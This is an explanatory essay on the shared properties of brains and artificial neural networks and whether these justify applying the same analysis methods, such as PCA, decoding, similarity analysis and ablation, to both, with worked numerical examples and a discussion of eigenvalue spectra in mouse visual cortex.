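# Which shared properties of brains and artificial neural networks justify using the same analysis methods on both

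## Brains, artificial networks and the methods used on both

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected elements. Engineers train it on examples until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Such networks now recognise images, translate text and hold conversations, but even their builders can rarely say how a trained network arrives at a given answer. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain this. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with brains for over a century, and researchers in both fields now use many of the same methods. They compress large recordings into a few dimensions, train simple classifiers to read information out of activity, silence parts of a system to see what goes wrong, and calculate how alike two systems are.

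Researchers usually justify using the same analysis methods on brains and artificial networks by pointing to properties the two share. Both have very many elements, spread information across them, respond nonlinearly, process their input in stages and get their organisation from the tasks they perform. How well these properties justify a given method depends on what input the method needs and what kind of answer it yields.

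### Units, layers and training

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. Some signals raise the voltage across the neuron's membrane and others lower it. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. Neuroscientists often summarise a neuron's activity as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

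An artificial neuron does a much simpler job. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

r = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7. Inputs of 1 and 2 give −1.3, so the output is 0. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) compares the sum inside the brackets to a neuron's membrane potential or input current, and r to its activity. The comparison is loose, because an artificial neuron produces a number rather than spikes. Both kinds of neuron can be called "units".

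In the simplest artificial networks the units stand in layers, and each layer takes its input only from the layer before. The nonlinearity is what makes the stack worthwhile: without f, any number of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum. The nearest thing in a brain is an area, a region whose neurons have similar connections and similar kinds of response. In primates, information about what an object is passes through a series of visual areas and reaches the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. Brain areas also send signals back to earlier areas, and neurons within an area connect to each other. Such loops are examples of recurrence. An artificial network is recurrent when the activity of its units at one moment feeds into their activity at the next:

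rₜ = f(W·rₜ₋₁ + V·xₜ + b)

Here W and V are tables of weights, W for the connections among the units and V for the connections from the input.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly don't use this kind of loop. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind today's models, processes text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. All the vectors then pass through a series of layers together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier.

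Training sets the weights, which start at random values. A program gives the network an example and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Many repetitions later the network performs the task. For most language models the initial task is to predict the next token. Brains acquire their connections through evolution, development and learning, by rules that neuroscientists know only in part. "Task optimisation" covers both cases: pressure to perform well shapes the network.

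### The activity matrix

If a researcher shows four pictures to a system and records the activity of three of its units, the results fit in a table with one row per picture and one column per unit.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Dog | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Car | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Truck | 2 | 8 | 5 |

This is an activity matrix. The rows can be stimuli, as here, or successive moments, or the tokens of a text. The entries can be firing rates, the outputs of artificial units, or the signals from a brain scanner. With scanner data, a column usually stands for a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a great many neurons. One row, such as (8, 2, 5) for the cat, is the system's representation of that picture, and can be thought of as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern of activity stands for. In this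 table, high activity in unit 1 with low activity in unit 2 goes with the feature "animal".

Most of the shared methods take only the table of recorded activity as input, sometimes with labels for the rows, and the numbers in it could have come from either a monkey or a program. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) argue in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that several methods developed on artificial networks can be used on brains without modification because they need only recordings of activity. Yang and Wang hold that, conversely, most techniques of systems neuroscience apply directly to artificial networks.

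### Five families of method

Researchers study the tuning of a single unit by finding which inputs make it respond most. Judging by the first column of the table, unit 1 prefers animals. Neuroscientists speak of a neuron's receptive field or preferred stimulus. In an artificial network, researchers can also compute the preferred stimulus by activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's response.

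Dimensionality reduction describes the whole table with fewer numbers. Units 1 and 2 always add up to 10 and unit 3 never changes, so one number per picture is enough to rebuild every entry. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard technique, finds the direction in the space of units along which the points vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. In this example, the direction "unit 1 minus unit 2" carries all the variation. Real recordings never reduce this exactly, so researchers keep the few directions that carry most of the variation.

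In decoding, a researcher trains a simple classifier or regression to predict a feature from the rows, then tests it on rows not used in training. Here "unit 1 minus unit 2" would work as a decoder for animals, since it is positive for the cat (6) and dog (4) and negative for the car (−8) and truck (−6). An encoding model instead predicts the activity from the features.

Similarity analysis compares two sets of representations and gives a single number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of rows in one system's activity matrix. In the example, the distance is 1.4 between cat and dog and 9.9 between cat and car. These distances form a four-by-four table, whatever the number of units. The researcher makes the same table for the other system and correlates the two, without having to match individual units, which may have no counterparts. Canonical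 correlation analysis (CCA) works directly on the activity matrices and finds weighted combinations of units in each system that rise and fall together.

Ablation silences a unit or a group of units and measures how the output changes. The activity matrix alone cannot predict this change, because it does not show how the next stage of the system uses each unit. Suppose the next stage computes "unit 1 minus unit 2" and reports an animal whenever the result is positive. Silencing unit 2 changes the results to 8, 7, 1 and 2, so the system mistakes the car and the truck for animals. If the next stage instead ignored unit 2 and checked only whether unit 1 exceeds 4, silencing unit 2 would change nothing, although the activity matrix before the intervention was the same. A researcher therefore needs access to the working system. Silencing a unit in an artificial network takes a line of code, but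 in an animal it requires surgery, drugs or optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

Neuroscience and machine learning often use different names for the same method. In a survey of neuroscience methods for interpretability researchers, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that what neuroscientists call decoding models, machine learning researchers call probes. In brain imaging, decoding from the pattern of signals across voxels is called multi-voxel pattern analysis.

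| Family | In neuroscience | In machine learning | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Receptive-field analysis | Activation maximisation, feature visualisation | One unit's responses and control of the stimulus |
| Dimensionality reduction | PCA and variants | PCA, t-SNE | An activity matrix |
| Decoding | Decoder, multi-voxel pattern analysis | Linear probe | An activity matrix with labels for the rows |
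| Similarity analysis | RSA | RSA, CCA | Two activity matrices for the same stimuli |
| Ablation | Lesion, inactivation | Ablation | A working system with units one can silence |

The vocabulary can also be confusing. Neuroscientists say a neuron that responds to several different things has "mixed selectivity", while machine learning researchers call such a unit "polysemantic". Both fields use "encoder" and "decoder", but in machine learning these often mean the two halves of a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

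### Marr's three levels

Researchers can run the same method on brains and artificial networks without knowing what kind of fact it has found. Neuroscientists usually sort such facts with a scheme from David Marr, who worked on theories of the brain before he moved to machine vision at MIT. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) introduces the scheme using the example of a supermarket cash register.

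The level of computation concerns what the machine does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four conditions define addition. The level of algorithm concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. With Arabic numerals, one adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine; Roman numerals would require a different procedure. The level of implementation concerns the physical device. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the cash register. An earlier version of this scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and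 Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels, with a separate level between the algorithm and the hardware for the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm.

The scheme is useful here because its levels are only loosely connected. A brain and an artificial network that both recognise cats share something at the level of computation, but they need not use the same algorithm, let alone the same machinery. He and colleagues place decoding, dimensionality reduction and similarity analysis at the level of algorithm and representation, and the selectivity of units and ablation at the level of implementation. Experiments on behaviour belong to the level of computation. Their placement of decoding seems a little generous, since, as they acknowledge, a decoder can show that information is present without showing what the system does with it. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring the algorithm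 from recordings of neurons, especially before knowing what problem the system has to solve.

The engineers who build an artificial network know its hardware completely and choose its training objective. Yet Keller and Eisenmann observe that language models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the data and the architecture. Engineers mostly lack knowledge of the middle level of this scheme, the procedure that training has produced.

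### How the methods came to be shared

For a long time neuroscientists concentrated on single neurons, partly because they could record little else. Marr traces this work from the amplifiers of the 1920s, which made nerve signals measurable, to the recordings of single neurons that followed from the late 1930s. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported cells in the frog's retina that responded best to a small black disc moving to and fro. An intact frog would turn towards the same disc and snap, which suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found cells in the visual cortex of cats that preferred edges at particular places. By 1972 Barlow was arguing that describing what single nerve cells respond to, and how they influence one another, would be enough to understand how the brain works.

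Marr had shared the excitement, but he thought that the 1970s brought no discoveries to match. His example was a "grandmother cell", which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Finding one would prove that it exists but would not explain why it is there or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells. Later work gave neuroscientists a different reason to look beyond single cells. As Barrett and colleagues recount, neurons with clear-cut tuning were relatively uncommon, while neurons with ambiguous tuning often held a good deal of information about the task, especially when researchers analysed them as a population. Meanwhile, new electrodes and microscopes let researchers record from hundreds of neurons at once. These recordings added many columns to the activity matrix, and methods that use all of them became prominent.

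Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early trainable network of the 1950s, was inspired by the brain, and the layered networks that later dominated image recognition borrowed from Hubel and Wiesel's findings. Neuroscience and artificial network research then drifted apart. In a 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues tried to bring them back together. They discussed tuning, ablation, dimensionality reduction and similarity analysis with examples from both fields, and proposed that neuroscientists could test new analysis methods on artificial networks.

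Interpretability has since followed a path similar to that of neuroscience. In 2020 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues proposed studying artificial networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight. Many units turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so researchers turned to patterns across units. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. He et al. note that this is in some ways the reverse of dimensionality reduction, because the set contains more features than the layer has units, whereas neuroscientists usually look for fewer.

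In March 2023, about a hundred researchers met at New York University for a workshop on AI, where speakers discussed ablation and probing as they would at a neuroscience conference. Grace Lindsay, who works at the university in psychology and data science, argued that neuroscience and AI research had become similar enough in their goals and methods to merge into a single field, "neural systems understanding". According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, she expected neuroscience to benefit most because, in her view, it was "not delivering" after more than a hundred years.

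Some people in neuroscience expect less from the exchange. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have taken from each other, notes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent the tools of neuroscience. It also argues that these tools work poorly on complex systems, biological or artificial, so interpretability researchers who adopt them face the same difficulties neuroscientists have long had.

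## The argument from shared properties

Shared properties justify using the same method on brains and artificial networks only with a further premise that connects those properties to the method. Researchers have relied on at least three such premises. Some hold that a method is legitimate wherever its assumptions hold. Others point out that neuroscience and interpretability face the same difficulty, and conclude that they should share tools. A third group expects brains and artificial networks to arrive at similar solutions, so that the same tools will find similar things in both. These arguments often appear together, but they support conclusions of very different strength.

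### Applicable, informative and comparable

PCA runs on any table of numbers, including stock prices. Take the small activity matrix of four pictures and three units. Relabel the rows as four trading days and the columns as the share prices of three companies, and leave the numbers alone. PCA subtracts each column's mean and then finds the weights v, one per column, that give the weighted sum with the largest variance:

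maximise vᵀCv, with v of length 1

The covariance matrix C holds the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair of columns. Here the first two columns each have a variance of 12.3, their covariance is −12.3, and the third column does not vary. The best weights are therefore 0.71, −0.71 and 0, so the main component is again the direction "unit 1 minus unit 2". The calculation does not use the labels, so it is the same whether the rows are pictures or trading days. For pictures, the component separates animals from vehicles, and for trading days it shows that the first company's shares rise when the second's fall.

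A method is applicable to data that meet its stated mathematical assumptions. PCA, for example, is applicable to share prices.

A method is informative when researchers can use it to learn something true about how a system works. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) uses a car's speedometer to show that accurate prediction is not enough. The pointer predicts the car's speed very accurately but plays no part in making the car move, so someone who predicts speed from the pointer may understand nothing about cars. A better sign of understanding is being able to say how the system's behaviour would change if its parts were different. If an analysis finds the component "unit 1 minus unit 2" in a network, the component passes this test if the next stage computes that difference, but not if the next stage only checks whether unit 1 exceeds 4, because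 changing unit 2 would then change the component but not the output. Findings that don't meet this standard can still be useful. Van Bree calls results about where and when the brain carries out a computation "premechanistic", because they narrow the search for a mechanism without describing one.

An analysis method gives comparable results for a brain and an artificial network when the same output means the same thing in both. Suppose PCA finds one dominant component in a monkey's visual cortex and one in an image classifier. The first might track the monkey's alertness, while the second separates animals from vehicles. Both findings would be correct, but it would be misleading to claim that the two systems share a one-dimensional structure.

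Whether two systems are comparable can also depend on the level of description. Van Bree describes both computer memory and DNA as systems that store symbols and read them out according to rules. They are comparable at Marr's level of algorithm but not at the level of implementation, because computer memory holds its symbols in transistors and DNA holds them in nucleotide bases.

The three arguments differ in which of these they can establish:

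| | Applicable | Informative | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from assumptions | Yes, one method at a time | No | No |
| Argument from a shared difficulty | No | Gives a reason to try the method | No |
| Argument from similar solutions | Takes it for granted | Yes, if the method already gives true answers in one of the systems | Yes, as far as the solutions overlap |

### The argument from assumptions

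Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes that neuroscientists try out their analysis methods on artificial networks. Her reason for thinking that they may do so comes to this:

1. Researchers may use a method on any data that meet the method's assumptions.
2. Data from brains and data from artificial networks both meet the assumptions of the method in question.
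3. Therefore researchers may use the method on both.

Lindsay says that the two systems need not work alike, even on an abstract level. She asks the reader to imagine two animals, perhaps of different species, performing the same cognitive task. Neuroscientists would expect a useful method to reveal something about the mechanism in each animal, whether the mechanisms turned out to be the same or different. She notes that running the same analysis on two systems is the main way to find out that they work differently. An interpretability researcher can therefore run PCA on a language model without believing that the model resembles a brain.

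The premise that a method can be used wherever its assumptions hold is hard to reject, but it would also justify using the same methods on share prices. Lindsay distinguishes three questions. The first is whether a method is technically sound, which mathematicians can settle by looking at the method and the data. The second is whether it yields interesting results. The third, which she cares about most, is whether it gives researchers insights they can act on, for example by designing an experiment that would come out differently if the insight were wrong. A method can be sound and yield interesting results without giving such insights, because complex nonlinear systems are, in her words, "easy to find stories in".

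Researchers need to check whether the data meet each method's assumptions. Data from artificial networks easily meet those of PCA, but usually not those of noise correlation analysis. To measure noise correlations, neuroscientists show an animal the same stimulus many times and test whether random variation in one neuron's response goes together with variation in another's. Most artificial networks respond identically every time they receive the same input, so there is no variation to measure. Researchers could add noise, but Lindsay warns that the result would then depend heavily on how they added it, and that the noise would have nothing to do with how the network works.

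A method may also rest on unstated assumptions. If an artificial network violates none of a method's explicit requirements and people still doubt that the method will explain it, Lindsay suspects that they rely on some looser belief about why the method is useful for brains. Her example is that brains come from evolution and from development under mainly local learning rules, in which a synapse changes according to what happens near it, whereas training an artificial network adjusts every weight to reduce one overall loss. She regards whether this difference undermines the methods as an empirical question, which researchers could examine by training networks with more brain-like learning rules.

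People run PCA because they expect the directions with the most variance to matter most. This is also an unstated assumption, since the mathematics requires only numbers. If unit 3 in the small table varied only between 4.9 and 5.1, PCA would rank it last, even if that tiny difference determined whether the next stage acted at all.

Another reason so many tools carry over, Lindsay argues, is that many systems neuroscientists already picture the brain as something like an artificial network, a collection of simple input-output devices working in parallel, and chose tools to suit that picture. If so, the tools' good fit with artificial networks partly reflects neuroscientists' assumptions about the brain, and would remain even if those assumptions were wrong.

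The argument from assumptions therefore depends on what "assumptions" includes. If it includes only the mathematical requirements, both premises are often true, but the conclusion is only that the method can be applied. If it also includes the unwritten beliefs that make the method worth using, a method whose assumptions were all met would be informative, but nobody yet knows whether brains or artificial networks meet them.

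### The argument from a shared difficulty

1. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face the same difficulty.
2. Researchers who face the same difficulty should use the same tools.
3. Therefore neuroscientists and interpretability researchers should share tools.

Barrett and colleagues describe the difficulty as working out how large numbers of connected elements transform representations over several stages to produce complex behaviour. Similarly, He and colleagues describe a joint challenge. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) starts from a "fundamental property" of brains and artificial networks: they process information in complex ways and can perform hard cognitive tasks, which makes their internal workings hard to understand.

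The two fields share this difficulty in general terms, but the details differ. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small, noisy sample of the neurons they study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists reasons why his own job is easier, starting with his ability to get every neuron's responses to as many stimuli as he likes. He thinks interpretability researchers should exploit such advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". That advice weighs against borrowing neuroscience's methods, since many of them are designed to work around limited access to neurons.

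Barrett and colleagues observe that artificial networks have been hard to understand even though researchers can measure everything in them. Lindsay concludes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck" in neuroscience. Both fields lack a description of how a network works that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activity values. She thinks it reasonable to expect that such a description exists for both brains and artificial networks, but she does not claim that this is guaranteed.

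The step from a shared difficulty to shared tools is much weaker. Meteorologists and economists both struggle to forecast large nonlinear systems, but meteorologists can start from known equations for the movement of air, and economists have nothing equivalent. Even within neuroscience, one difficulty has several remedies. According to the conference report *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, a speaker named Williams said that there are many right ways to look at neural data and that the choice depends on the data and the question. Barrett and colleagues similarly concede about their own proposal that methods that are informative for artificial networks may not be appropriate for brains, because nobody knows whether the two use similar representations and algorithms.

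A defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker premise, that a tool that has helped with a difficulty in one field is worth trying on the same difficulty in another. This seems right, and it applies to experience with the tools as well as the tools themselves. *Probing artificial neural networks* draws on decades of neuroscience to advise machine learning researchers on choosing a probe's direction (decoding or encoding) and expressivity (how complicated a relationship it can pick up), both of which depend on what the researcher wants to find out. Such advice applies in both fields because it concerns the probe, which works the same way on any activity matrix.

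The modest premise is also most convincing when the shared difficulty is narrow. A neuroscientist with recordings of a thousand neurons, an interpretability researcher with a layer of a thousand units and an investor with a thousand share prices all have too many variables to inspect. PCA helps all three with that problem, but PCA alone doesn't show them why the variables change as they do.

### The argument from similar solutions

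1. Brains and artificial networks face similar tasks under similar constraints.
2. Systems that face similar tasks under similar constraints arrive at similar solutions.
3. A method that reveals the solution in one system will reveal a similar solution in the other.
4. Therefore the same methods will find similar things in brains and artificial networks, and researchers can compare the results directly.

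A summary of a podcast interview with Olah from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours contains a short version of this argument. Evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) have faced similar challenges, so there is "every reason to think" that they often converge on similar solutions. Of the three arguments, only this one could show that results are comparable, but it also depends on far more facts about the world.

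*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) disputes the strongest version of the argument, which holds that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best way to represent reality. The paper argues that systems arrive at similar solutions only to the extent that they share constraints, including senses, goals, energy supply and training data. It predicts that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would not develop human representations. On this account, some systems share some representations, so researchers would have to establish the overlap case by case before comparing results.

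A given method might not reveal an overlap even if one exists. Lindsay cites work on recurrent artificial networks in which similarity analysis picked up features unrelated to the networks' function. The analysis could therefore make two systems with the same solution look different, or two with different solutions look alike.

In practice, researchers often reverse the argument and infer from similar analysis results that a brain and an artificial network solve a task in similar ways. This does not follow, because PCA gives exactly the same component for the pictures and the share prices in the relabelled table, and that does not show that the stock market works like a system that recognises cats. Predicting brain activity well is not enough either. In *Researchers Comparing DNNs to Brains Need to Adopt Standard Methods of Science*, Bowers objects that the case for similar representations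 rests largely on how well deep neural networks (DNNs) predict brain activity, whereas scientists normally support a causal claim by varying one factor at a time and checking whether the model accounts for the results.

It can be circular to justify using the same analysis methods on brains and artificial networks by arguing that both reach similar solutions. Much of the evidence for similar solutions comes from similarity analysis and from regressions that predict brain activity, so anyone who uses that evidence to justify these methods has already assumed that they are justified. Avoiding this requires independent evidence, for instance from interventions or behaviour.

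### A study that combines the arguments

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, apply measures from brain research to GPT-2-medium, a small language model by current standards. They expect the measures to transfer because brains and language models both process information in parallel across many channels and develop over time, because recent theories propose principles of organisation that may hold across very different systems, and because the measures require few assumptions about how a system is built. The third reason belongs to the argument from assumptions, and the second is closer to the argument from similar solutions.

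They recorded 128 channels of activity while the model produced 256 tokens, and repeated this 15 times in each of five conditions. In one condition the model worked on prompts that called for structured reasoning. In the others it repeated a word or phrase, wrote under very random sampling, or worked with damaged attention heads or weights. One of their measures is the Hurst exponent H, which is about 0.5 for a signal whose fluctuations are unrelated over time and higher when they persist. They combined it with a measure of how much the synchrony among the channels varies. Before doing so they converted H into a score:

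score = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

An exponent of 0.7 gets the full score of 1, and an exponent of 0.9 gets 0.41. Ugail and Howard took 0.7 from recordings of electrical activity in awake brains. The combined index was higher for structured reasoning than for the other conditions, and it stayed higher when they changed the layers, channels and random seeds.

Both measures can be applied to a language model because they need little more than a series of numbers, and the index does distinguish the conditions. It is less clear whether the index is informative about how the model reasons, because a measure can distinguish conditions without explaining what produces the difference. The optimal exponent of 0.7 is borrowed from waking brains, and it is the right optimum for a language model only if the exponent means the same thing in both. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that they lacked a principled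 value for transformers and treat 0.7 as a rule of thumb. They also point out that a model's "time" is measured in tokens, which have no direct equivalent in seconds. Recalculating the index with other optimal values would show how far the ranking of the conditions depends on using 0.7.

### The objection that the properties are too general

Weather and economies have several of the listed properties. The atmosphere is high-dimensional and nonlinear, and a storm is a pattern spread across a wide region. An economy has many interacting parts at several levels, from workers to firms to industries, and competition shapes it somewhat as training shapes a network. If these properties were enough to make decoding and ablation informative about brains, the same methods should also be informative about weather and economies.

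This objection does not weaken the argument from assumptions, because a method that applies to many things still applies to brains and artificial networks. Meteorologists use PCA, under the name "empirical orthogonal functions", without implying that the atmosphere resembles a brain. The objection is much more damaging to anyone who infers from the shared properties that a method will be informative or that its results will be comparable.

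A defender can answer by naming more specific properties. Lindsay points out that artificial neurons and, at least in outline, real ones both respond to a weighted sum of their inputs. A linear decoder also computes a weighted sum of the units' activity, so whatever it can extract from that activity, a neuron in the next stage could roughly extract as well. A decoder applied to weather data lacks this meaning because no part of the atmosphere reads out air pressure in this way. Brains and trained networks also have tasks, unlike a hurricane, so a researcher can silence a part and measure how much worse the system performs.

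Economies are harder to exclude, because traders act on weighted sums of prices whenever they follow a market index, and firms can fail. The more specific properties therefore explain why some methods make more sense for brains and artificial networks than for the weather, but other systems have these properties too. These properties also establish only what the next stage could read, not what it actually reads.

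### The same gaps in inference

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that researchers in both fields also tend to conclude too much from the same kinds of evidence. They propose five principles for inferring a mechanism from observations, and warn more generally that what researchers see depends on how they measure it.

The first principle is to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. PCA yields components and tuning analysis yields tuned units, so researchers tend to explain the system in terms of whichever their method produced. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons, so an explanation based only on those neurons would have been incomplete. In artificial networks, too, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor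 guide to its importance. Hu and colleagues add that single units can still be the right choice, since manipulating some interpretable units does change a network's behaviour.

Both brains and artificial neural networks can contain information that they don't use. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they learned. Researchers can test whether a system uses information by removing or changing it and checking whether later stages or behaviour change as expected.

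Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the part does. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, later components can partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, and the amount of compensation varies with the input. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation they think a part performs and to derive predictions from it, including which quantities should stay the same.

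The remaining principles concern how the parts fit together and which features of the explanation are stable. While a mouse holds a planned movement in mind during a delay, both halves of its anterior lateral motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either half can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Experimenters could not have learned this by studying one half alone. As an example of stability, Hu and colleagues cite language models in which the algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. A researcher who finds this should probably describe the mechanism in terms of the algorithm.

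These parallels make the argument from a shared difficulty more specific. Knowing that complex systems are hard to understand does not suggest a particular remedy, but recognising that information may be present and unused suggests testing whether the system uses it. The same experiment makes sense in both fields, though it is far easier to carry out in an artificial network. The support for a full parallel is uneven. Hu and colleagues give examples from both brains and artificial networks for the first three principles, but illustrate the organisation of parts with the mouse experiment alone and stability with artificial networks alone. Their paper proposes the principles but does not test whether researchers who follow them reach better explanations.

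The shared gaps are also poor evidence that the systems are alike, because most of the gaps come from the methods. For example, a decoder might recover the month from toy makers' share prices, whether or not any trader pays attention to the calendar. Neuroscience and interpretability would face the gap between information that is present and information that is used even if brains and artificial networks had nothing else in common. The parallel instead supports holding both fields to the same standard of evidence.

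Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world. They do not claim that results transfer, since the model may rely on computations quite different from those that produced its training data. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) also holds that interpretability can yield theoretical insights for brain science even if the mechanisms in models differ from those in the brain. A neuroscientist could take an algorithm found in a language model, work out its predictions for recordings from people, and test them without assuming that the two systems solve the problem in the same way.

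## High dimensionality and the search for simpler structure

Brains and artificial networks are both high-dimensional in the sense that their activity matrices can have many thousands of columns. This gives researchers a reason to want a shorter description, but whether one exists depends on how the units vary together, which researchers have to measure in each system.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

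Suppose an animal watches a pattern that drifts across a screen in direction θ, and three of its neurons respond with 5 + 3 cos θ, 5 + 3 sin θ and a constant 5. Together, the three responses give a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. The third neuron never changes, so the activity varies in only two directions, and the points form a circle. The circle is a one-dimensional curve because θ alone determines the position on it. If the third neuron responded with 5 + 3 cos 2θ instead, the circle would bend into the rim of a saddle. The activity would then vary in three directions, but the curve would still be one-dimensional.

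Mathematicians call such a curve or surface a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close even if it bends overall. Researchers can estimate its dimension by counting the recorded points within a given radius of one point. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Neuroscientists often use the word more loosely. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of research on motor cortex, uses "neural manifold" for the limited region of the space that activity occupies during typical movements. In practice, that region is often a flat subspace, which researchers find with a linear method.

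### Principal component analysis and the participation ratio

PCA finds directions, so it would need three components to describe the saddle's rim, even though one number is enough. In the table of four pictures and three units, subtracting the column means of 4.5, 5.5 and 5 turns the cat's row (8, 2, 5) into (3.5, −3.5, 0).

With m rows, and with x standing for the entries after subtraction, the value in the covariance matrix C for units i and j is

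Cᵢⱼ = (x₁ᵢx₁ⱼ + x₂ᵢx₂ⱼ + … + xₘᵢxₘⱼ) / (m − 1)

A positive value means that the two units tend to rise and fall together. The directions v that PCA finds all satisfy

Cv = λv

Multiplying such a direction by C only scales it by the factor λ. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, or principal components, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the activity along its direction. The researcher sorts the components from largest to smallest eigenvalue, keeps the first few and computes each picture's position along them. In the example, the eigenvalues are 24.7, 0 and 0, and the positions along the first component are 4.95 for the cat, 3.54 for the dog, −4.95 for the car and −3.54 for the truck.

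The sorted list of eigenvalues is the eigenvalue spectrum. Researchers often condense it into a single number, the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The activity varies in three directions, but it counts as two-dimensional because one direction carries most of the variance. Another common measure is the number of components needed to reach some share of the variance. In this example, that number is two for 75% and three for 90%.

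These measures work well when the spectrum drops sharply after a few components, but many spectra decline gradually. Suppose the nth eigenvalue is 1/n. The first 1,000 components then have a participation ratio of about 34, the first 10,000 about 58 and the first million about 126. The ratio keeps growing because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. Two laboratories could therefore study the same tissue and report different dimensions just because one measured more of the spectrum.

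### Spectra in visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found a similar spectrum in the visual cortex of awake mice. They recorded responses to natural images and found that the variance of the nth component fell as 1/n. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but that does not fully explain the result, because the pattern in the neural responses persisted after they removed the correlations from the images.

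The exponent matters because it reflects a trade-off between efficiency and smoothness. A population carries the most information when its spectrum is flat, because each direction then adds something new. But if the spectrum is too flat, the code is no longer smooth, and nearly identical images produce very different activity. Stringer and colleagues argued that a code stays smooth only if its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as 1/n. In their measurements, the mouse cortex was at this limit, making its code as efficient as it could be while remaining smooth.

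Their estimate relied on cross-validated PCA. Ordinary PCA mixes the variance that the images cause with random variation in the neurons' responses. The experimenters therefore showed each image twice, found the components from one set of responses, and measured how closely the activity along each component agreed between the two sets. As *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* explains, only the signal should agree across repeats.

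Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that noise also changes the directions of the components that cross-validated PCA finds, so the variance along them is not the variance along the true signal directions. In simulations with a known exponent, the method's estimates were too low. They developed an estimator that calculates noise-corrected averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and higher powers, then fits a spectrum to those averages. For the original seven recordings, each of roughly 10,000 neurons and 2,800 images, it gave a spectrum with a bend. The first ten or so eigenvalues fall with an exponent of about 0.5 and the rest with an exponent of about 1.2, so no part of the spectrum follows 1/n.

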